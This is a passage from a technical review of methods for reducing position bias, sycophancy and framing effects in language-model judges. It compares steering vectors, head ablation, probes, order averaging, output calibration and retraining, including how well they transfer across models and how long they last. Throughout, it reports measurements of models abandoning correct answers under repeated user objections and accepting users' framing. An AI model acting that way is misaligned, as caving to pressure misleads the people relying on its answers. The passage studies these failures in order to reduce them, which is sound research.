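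Baez and colleagues also applied both vectors to Llama, setting the strength of each separately. The lowest rates they reached while the replies remained usable were 9% for factual sycophancy and 7% for opinion sycophancy, compared with 11% and 14% for a single vector built from all the examples. This advantage comes partly from having two strengths to adjust. If the combined vector is roughly the average of the other two, adjusting them separately can reproduce every setting of the combined vector and add others, and a search over more settings will usually find a lower minimum.

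With two models the study can't say which pattern is typical, or whether it depends on size, family or training.

### Why a vector cannot simply be copied

Training doesn't determine which number in the residual stream stands for what. If every vector in a model's stream were rotated by the same matrix $Q$ and all the weights were adjusted to match, the model would give the same answers, but a steering vector $v$ would have to become $Qv$ to have the same effect. A quarter turn in two dimensions, for example, changes (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the original. The *CogBias* probes transfer poorly between Llama and Qwen, as one would expect if the two models' coordinates differ in this way. The number of dimensions often differs too, with 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B's stream and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B's.

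The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 7 and 12, together with all their weights, does not change what the model computes. Layer numbers carry some meaning because layers run in sequence, but models differ in how many layers they have.

A researcher can try to translate the coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran the same neutral sentences through models $A$ and $B$ and fitted a linear map between their activations,

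$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

If a steering vector $\delta$ shifts $h_A$, the corresponding shift in $B$ is $M(h_A+\delta)+b-(Mh_A+b) = M\delta$, so the constant $b$ cancels. A probe needs the opposite route. It computes a score $w\cdot h_A$, so to use it on model $B$ one first converts $B$'s activations into $A$'s with a second map, $h_A \approx N h_B + c$. The score becomes

$$w\cdot(Nh_B + c) = (N^\top w)\cdot h_B + w\cdot c,$$

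and the translated probe is $N^\top w$.

Sadeghi and Becker translated probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

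Earlier attempts also had partial success. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects when translated to the 8-billion-parameter model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that translated vectors could make a model reply in some languages but not others, and that vectors for following format instructions transferred less well. The method in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the map's constant term to the translated vector. By the argument above, this term should cancel, so including it adds the same unrelated shift to every vector.

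None of these studies translated a vector for position bias. For now, a developer with access to the target model's activations would do better to build a new vector for that model.

### The same recipe on a related model

Refitting avoids the problem of coordinates but doesn't guarantee the same result. Nadaf's recipe for naming a word's category worked 90% of the time in the base Gemma-2-9B and 9% of the time in the base Llama-3.1-8B. Steering generally worked better on tasks that a model could already do without examples, so some of these differences reflect the model's ability rather than how it represents the task.

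*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that further training can change which heads are important, although findings should carry over most easily in this case because the new model starts with the original's coordinates and head numbers. The researchers compared two ordinary models with versions made by reasoning distillation, which trains a small model on the written reasoning of a much larger one. In 50 dilemmas based on the trolley problem, each model chose between a group labelled "criminal" and another group. The researchers ablated heads that attended strongly to the label and recorded the change in the probability of choosing the criminals.

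| Model | Probability of choosing the criminals | Head with the largest effect | Change when ablated (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | Layer 8, head 7 | 0.23 |
| Distilled Llama | 58.6% | Layer 30, head 29 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.4% | Layer 20, head 24 | 1.58 |
| Distilled Qwen | 95.7% | Layer 6, head 11 | 0.38 |

The most influential head was in layer 8 of the original Llama but in layer 30, near the output, of the distilled version. In Qwen it went from layer 20 to layer 6, so distillation has no consistent effect on the head's depth. A developer who had ablated head 7 in layer 8 of the original Llama would have no reason to expect the same edit to help in the distilled version.

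The effects are tiny, though. Removing the top head from the distilled Llama changes a probability of nearly 59% by about one percentage point, so most of the preference must come from elsewhere. Aggarwal and colleagues call these heads bias-driving, yet they report every change as an increase after ablation, which, read literally, would mean that the heads had been holding the bias back. Also, only the distilled models' probabilities exclude invalid answers, which exaggerates the contrast with the original models.

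The table is therefore stronger evidence that a ranking of heads can change than that a bias moved from one place to another. Both this result and the unreliable transfer of Owusu and colleagues' small anchoring circuits are reasons to repeat the search after further training.

### Models that remain untested

The steering and distillation experiments above used models with at most 12 billion parameters. There is little evidence from larger models. Mukherjee and Sitaram could not edit their five largest judges, and in *CogBias*, which steered models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, random vectors did almost as well as learned ones. PINE is an exception because its proof of invariance does not depend on model size.

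There is also little evidence on models that reason at length before they answer. Shaik and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of their Qwen3 judges. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues steered written reasoning toward mentioning a cue rather than resisting it. Yang and colleagues' steering against document-order bias helped GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, less than it helped Llama. In a reasoning model, an edit at the end of the prompt has to keep its effect through hundreds or thousands of generated tokens, while an edit at every token disturbs the reasoning throughout. Results from single-letter answers don't show which edit would work better.

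The question matters because reasoning reduces position bias but doesn't eliminate it. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. They had predicted a gap below 0.05 for three judges built to reason (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2), but only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap that small, at 0.038. Outsiders can't edit GPT-5.4 or Gemini, but DeepSeek V3.2 has open weights, so a well-equipped laboratory could test these interventions on it, though none of the studies described here did.

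### Transfer results by study

| Study | What the researchers reused | Where they used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Steering vectors | New questions, same dataset | Worked on average, wrong direction on about a third of questions |
| Nadaf | Function vectors | New wordings | Mostly small losses |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Position heads | New benchmarks | Bias gap fell by 51% |
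| Shaik and colleagues | Flip probes | New benchmark | AUROC of 0.69–0.85 |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Style vectors | Summaries and emails | Many weaker, some stronger |
| Nguyen, Cox and colleagues | Vectors for mentioning a cue | Other cues and datasets | Similar to the destination's own vector, which often did little |
| Baez and colleagues | Sycophancy vectors | Facts to opinions and back | Full effect in Gemma, a third to a half in Llama |
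| Sadeghi and Becker | Translated probes and vectors | Other model families | Probes kept 81–91%, vectors usually less |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | The search for influential heads | Distilled versions | Different top head in both families |

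## Whether internal fixes last longer than prompts, averaging and retraining

A durable fix keeps working when users reorder options, reword questions, argue with the answer or ask for long replies. It also keeps working if the developer later fine-tunes the model or compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. Internal edits, prompts, order averaging, output calibration and retraining all face these changes, and order averaging withstands several of them by construction.

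### New orders and wordings

New orders are easy to test because a researcher can list them all. Among the internal methods, only PINE guarantees the same answer in every order. Ablating position heads and steering against a positional rule reduce the dependence on order but don't eliminate it.

A test can only sample the possible wordings of a question. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, which the steering studies of moral judgment lacked. It contains 24,070 two-option decisions from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. A language model rewrites each decision to favour the option that the tested model had rejected. The rewrite may retell the scenario in terms of a value such as freedom or care, stress short-term consequences for one option and long-term ones for the other, or describe one option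 more vividly.

Some of the framed rewrites probably change facts they are supposed to preserve. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim of harm. Neutral paraphrases also changed many decisions, roughly 20% in Llama-3.1-8B, 16% in Mistral-7B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 28.6%, 21.9% and 32.3% for the framed rewrites.

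The team's remedy, VALIGN, combines a prompt with two internal edits. The prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let its core values decide. The first edit adds a vector $w$, taken from the model's activations when the researchers ask which values guide its decisions. The other edit removes the four directions $v_i$ along which the time and vividness framings changed the activations most:

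$$h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4}(h^*\cdot v_i)\,v_i, \qquad h^* = h + \alpha w.$$

VALIGN lowered the overall flip rate to 13.2% in Llama, 18.2% in Mistral and 21.1% in Qwen. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped in Llama when the researchers left out one part of VALIGN at a time.

| Framing | No intervention | Full method | Without the prompt | Without the value vector | Without the projection |
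|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9 | 12.8 | 23.7 | 28.7 | 11.9 |
| Time | 30.2 | 13.3 | 39.0 | 12.5 | 45.6 |
| Vividness | 17.4 | 13.4 | 31.1 | 13.2 | 32.5 |

Without the prompt, the two internal edits made the model less stable than no intervention under the time and vividness framings. The improvement therefore came from combining the edits with the prompt. The value vector contributed nothing under either of those framings, and the projection contributed nothing under the time framing.

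For comparison, Hwang and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for an objective evaluation, and the flip rate rose to between 51% and 53% in all three models. They conclude that such prompts amplify framing bias. But answers chosen at random between two options would also flip about half the time, so the prompt may have made the answers almost random, or the test may have misread them. A low flip rate is also ambiguous, because a model that always answers A never flips between wordings, so researchers need to swap the labels as well.

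### Repeated pressure and long answers

Genadi et al. and Baez et al. both tested steering against a single objection, but users who disagree with a model often object more than once. A fixed steering vector has the same strength at every turn while the user's arguments accumulate, so steering that withstands one objection could fail after several.

SycEval would be a suitable test. It follows a right answer with four increasingly forceful rebuttals: plain disagreement, a claim to authority, a justification and a citation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran it, along with two other benchmarks, on unedited models. The final versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 gave up right answers at rates of 43%, 68% and 46%. Repeating this with a steered model would show at which rebuttal, if any, the steering stops working.

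An edit applied at every generation step acts once on a one-letter answer but hundreds of times on an essay. In *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026), steering only the last token left MMLU accuracy flat at every strength, since the model answers those questions in a single step, while steering every token reduced accuracy from 80% to 36%. Accuracy on a one-letter test is therefore weak evidence of how the same edit affects a long reply.

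They also steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters toward longer or shorter reasoning. Steering toward longer reasoning worked gradually until the replies reached the 2,048-token limit or collapsed. Steering toward shorter reasoning cut its length by only 12–30%, depending on the model, before the steering failed abruptly. The exact thresholds are uncertain because they tested each strength on about ten prompts.

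Avoiding repeated edits does not always work. In the steering experiment on conflicting documents, editing every generation step helped Llama much more than editing only the first.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

Developers often train a model further after its release. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether steering survives this when it is built into the weights. If $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and $d$ is a direction of length one, the new matrix

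$$W' = W + a\,dd^\top W$$

amplifies whatever the matrix writes along $d$. A negative $a$ suppresses it. The edit then costs nothing at run time, but this construction cannot absorb a constant vector of the kind used in most bias experiments.

Glass and colleagues amplified a direction for brief answers in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained every weight further. If $L$ is the average answer length, the share of the effect that survives is

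$$\frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{after training}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{edited}}}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit cut answers from 170 tokens to 85, and supervised fine-tuning on example replies shortened them further to 70, so the share of the edit's effect that remained was 118%. Across the models, the average share was 73% after supervised fine-tuning and 103% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The 73% average is not typical of any model, since three kept the whole effect, one kept 29%, and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it.

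Another edit suppressed a behaviour that appeared in about 0.1% of the later supervised training examples, and only 31% of the edit's effect remained after that training. An edit's durability seems to depend on whether the new data reinforce the behaviour it suppressed, although the study did not vary the amount of such data.

Further training reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights in every run, even those where the old behaviour returned. The models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way. Developers therefore can't confirm that an edit still works by checking that it is still in the weights, and have to test the model's answers.

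Further supervised fine-tuning is a particular concern for edits that suppress sycophancy, because ordinary instruction data may reward agreement and so work against the edit. Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy in three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training, such as DPO.

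A vector applied at run time avoids part of this problem, because a developer can recompute it after each update. The old vector may also still help. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improved mathematical performance in one version of a model usually also improved it in the base, instruction-tuned or maths-tuned versions of the same model. This result may not extend to biases, since circuits for anchoring transferred poorly between such versions. No one seems to have directly tested a position-bias or sycophancy edit after a model update.

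### Compressed models

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but slightly changes every activation. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports that, across 16 models, internal representations changed about three times as much at 4 bits as at 8 on two of its three measures. This result does not show whether an edit stops working after quantisation.

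Bhandari and Wade tested steering itself by building a new vector at each precision. The new vectors closely resembled the originals, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more at 8 bits and 0.95 to 0.99 at 4 bits. To compare side effects fairly, they raised the steering strength until each version of a model showed the same change in sentiment, then measured the loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems. At 8 bits, the loss differed from that at full precision by one percentage point, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to 0.7. At 4 bits, the interval ran from −6.7 to 3.3, too wide to tell whether the loss was similar to that at full precision. Compression alone lowered the 4-bit Mistral's accuracy far more, from 54.5% to 36.5%.

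Reusing the old vector is a harder test. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) used a token-dependent mixture of vectors to steer two 2-billion-parameter models away from toxic text, then transferred the mixture from the full-precision models to their 4-bit versions. The transferred mixture never left significantly more toxicity than one refitted on the 4-bit model.

These results are encouraging for steering in general. Position bias may require a more precise correction, because it determines the answer when the options are nearly tied, and a small error in the size of the correction can then change that answer. Bhandari and Wade plan to include sycophancy, but their published results cover only sentiment and the length of reasoning.

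### What order averaging guarantees and costs

If order averaging uses every order, its result cannot depend on the order in which the question arrived, because reordering the input only reorders the terms of the sum:

$$\bar P(c) = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi} P(c \mid \pi),$$

where $c$ is the content of an option, $K$ the number of options and $\pi$ runs over their orders. For the workshop question, the probabilities of keeping the promise were 0.70 and 0.45, so the average is 0.575 whichever option the user lists first.

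Averaging over every order of the answer options doubles the number of runs when there are two options. Four options have 24 orders, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions needs 24,000 runs. Using only the four rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC reduces this to 4,000. Each option still appears once in every position and under every letter, so averaging the log-probabilities cancels any constant preference for a position or letter.

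Rotation alone doesn't guarantee invariance. The 24 orders fall into six cycles, so a question that arrives as ACBD gets different rotations from one that arrives as ABCD. The developer can fix this by sorting the options first, for instance alphabetically, and then rotating them, so that the model gets the same four prompts whatever the user's order. Sorting without rotating would also guarantee invariance, and with a single run, but the answer would still be biased because the alphabetically first option would get every advantage of first place.

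Averaging over every order of 20 documents would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ runs, so only rotations or a sample of orders are practical. Averaging also requires answers that a program can combine, such as letters, scores or verdicts, so it doesn't work for essays. It doesn't remove the influence of a user's opinion that appears in every prompt.

### Dividing out a label preference

PriDe, the output fix that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, calibrates the label probabilities with a small set of questions, which it asks in all $K$ rotations. For each question, it takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of label $\ell$,

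$$\hat p(\ell) \propto \left(\prod_{s=1}^{K} P_s(\ell)\right)^{1/K}, \qquad P'(\ell) \propto \frac{P(\ell)}{\hat p(\ell)}.$$

PriDe reorders the options in a small set of questions so that each label holds every option once. The content then contributes equally to each label's mean, so differences between the means reflect the model's preference for the label and its position. PriDe averages the estimates of this preference over the set and divides the model's probabilities on all other questions by the result.

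In the workshop example, A received probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55 in the two orders, and B received 0.30 and 0.45. Their geometric means, scaled to sum to one, are 0.63 and 0.37. Dividing each label's probabilities by its mean and rescaling gives "keep the promise" a probability of 0.58 in both orders. On a question where the push toward A was weaker, the same correction would favour B.

If the small set contains 5% of the questions and each question has four options, the average is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 runs per question. The developer needs access to the label probabilities but not to the activations.

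### One bias score, two factors

Averaging and calibration can look equally good on a common bias score while changing different things. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) explains why with an exact identity. The researchers ask each question in every rotation and record $f(r)$, the share of all answers that fall on letter $r$. The score is the standard deviation of these shares, which is zero when the model uses all letters equally.

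If a model sticks to the same content in every rotation, that content lands once on each letter, so the question adds no unevenness. All of it comes from the questions that flip. If $g(r)$ is the share of answers on letter $r$ among those questions alone, then

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = \text{flip rate}\times\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

and therefore

$$\text{std}(f) = \text{flip rate}\times\text{std}(g).$$

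The last factor is positional skew, which measures how strongly the answers that flip lean toward particular letters. Suppose one model flips on 60% of four-option questions, and 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of those answers fall on A, B, C and D. Another model flips on only 15%, but those answers split 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%. Both models have a bias score of 0.021.

The team compared PriDe with the reversal product, a method that presents a question's options in the given order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities of each option. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are converted from averages on a log scale. The accuracy range is how many percentage points accuracy changes when the correct option always has one letter rather than another.

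| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range | Accuracy (points) | Consistently wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe changes which positions the model picks on questions where its answer flips when the options are reordered, but nearly as many questions still flip. It stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping and made 2.7% start. The reversal product removes flips, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order grew by more than accuracy did. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model settled on the wrong option it had already chosen most often.

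Averaging two runs, one with the options reversed, also cannot cancel every preference among four letters. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference that falls evenly from A to D, such as (3, 1, −1, −3), cancels. A preference for A alone, (3, −1, −1, −1), averages to (1, −1, −1, 1), which still favours A and D.

By the same identity, a fixed steering vector near the output does almost the same thing as dividing by a fixed label preference, so PriDe can correct this constant part of the bias without access to the model's internals. An internal edit is worth the extra access if it also removes order effects that differ from question to question, which should lower the flip rate. The gap reductions that Mukherjee and Sitaram report for position heads don't show whether the constant or the question-specific part of the bias shrank.

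Some current models have little positional bias left to remove on exam questions. Ok and colleagues gave three closed models MMLU questions with the answer options in four rotated orders, and repeated one of the orders. When the order changed, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6% of its answers and GPT-5.6-Terra changed 6.7%, about as many as when the order stayed the same. GPT-6-Luna changed 21.0% of its answers after reordering and 16.8% after repetition.

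### Retraining the model

Training can make a model's judgments less sensitive to the order of the options but still leave the model easy to sway. *Consistency Is Not Validity* trained a Gemma 4 model to write moral arguments, using dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie, so an argument earned credit only if it won in both positions.

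Training roughly halved the policy's flip rate on ambiguous moral scenarios, to 6.6%, but the policy accepted the user's framing more often than before, in 7.5% of advice posts. Accepted framings also rose according to a larger judge model that was not used in training. The policy's accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

The gain in stability did not extend to another task. When the trained model judged pairs of short arguments, its flip rate rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. Retraining is permanent in that it does not have to be reapplied to each prompt, but its benefit can be as narrow as that of a steering vector.

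A prompt with four worked examples did better on the original measure, cutting flips to 2.1% without any training. It also reduced how often the model sided with whoever told the story, from 45.3% to 26.8%. But with this prompt, the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. Both methods taught the model to commit to a verdict, and accepting the prompt's premises may be the quickest way to reach one.

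The stage of training at which developers intervene may also matter. Yang, Zehr and colleagues argue that fixes should start with the data for earlier stages, because sycophancy is already high after supervised fine-tuning. Their measurements show when the behaviour appears, but not at which stage it is easiest to remove. Even if preference training did not create sycophancy, it could still correct it if the comparisons penalised giving in, much as it corrected about half of the biased verdicts in the self-preference experiment.

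### Choosing between the routes

The table compares the routes for a model that someone else has already trained.

| Route | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Effect on other behaviour | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt text | A few tokens | From gains to large losses | None |
| Order averaging | Answers or option probabilities | One run for each added order | Can make wrong answers consistent | Invariance to order, with all orders or a fixed set |
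| Output calibration | Label probabilities | About 0.15 runs with four options | Small in tests | Only if the label preference is constant |
| Retraining | Weights or a fine-tuning service | None | Depends on the data | None |
| Head ablation or steering | Activations | Almost none | From negligible to severe | None |
| PINE | The attention computation | Double for two answers, about eight times for 20 documents | Mixed effect on accuracy | Invariance to the order of unchanged segments |

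For a choice between two options, order averaging is the obvious default. It works on closed models, needs only one additional run, and keeps its guarantee after fine-tuning or quantisation because that guarantee comes from the set of prompts rather than the model. PINE's proof also holds after an update, but PINE needs access to the attention computation and uses about as much compute as averaging when there are two answers. Head ablation that takes little compute could still make sense for a judge that handles millions of comparisons, if its operator can tolerate some remaining flips.

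For sycophancy and framing effects, there is no complete list of presentations to average over, so the main alternatives to internal edits are prompts and retraining. Prompts are easy to try, but their effects are unpredictable. In *CogBias*, an instruction to avoid bias helped with stereotypes but lowered accuracy on judgment questions. Retraining needs suitable data and may have to start early. A steering vector is quick to build and switch off, which makes it attractive for experiments, but developers have to measure its strength and side effects again after every model update.
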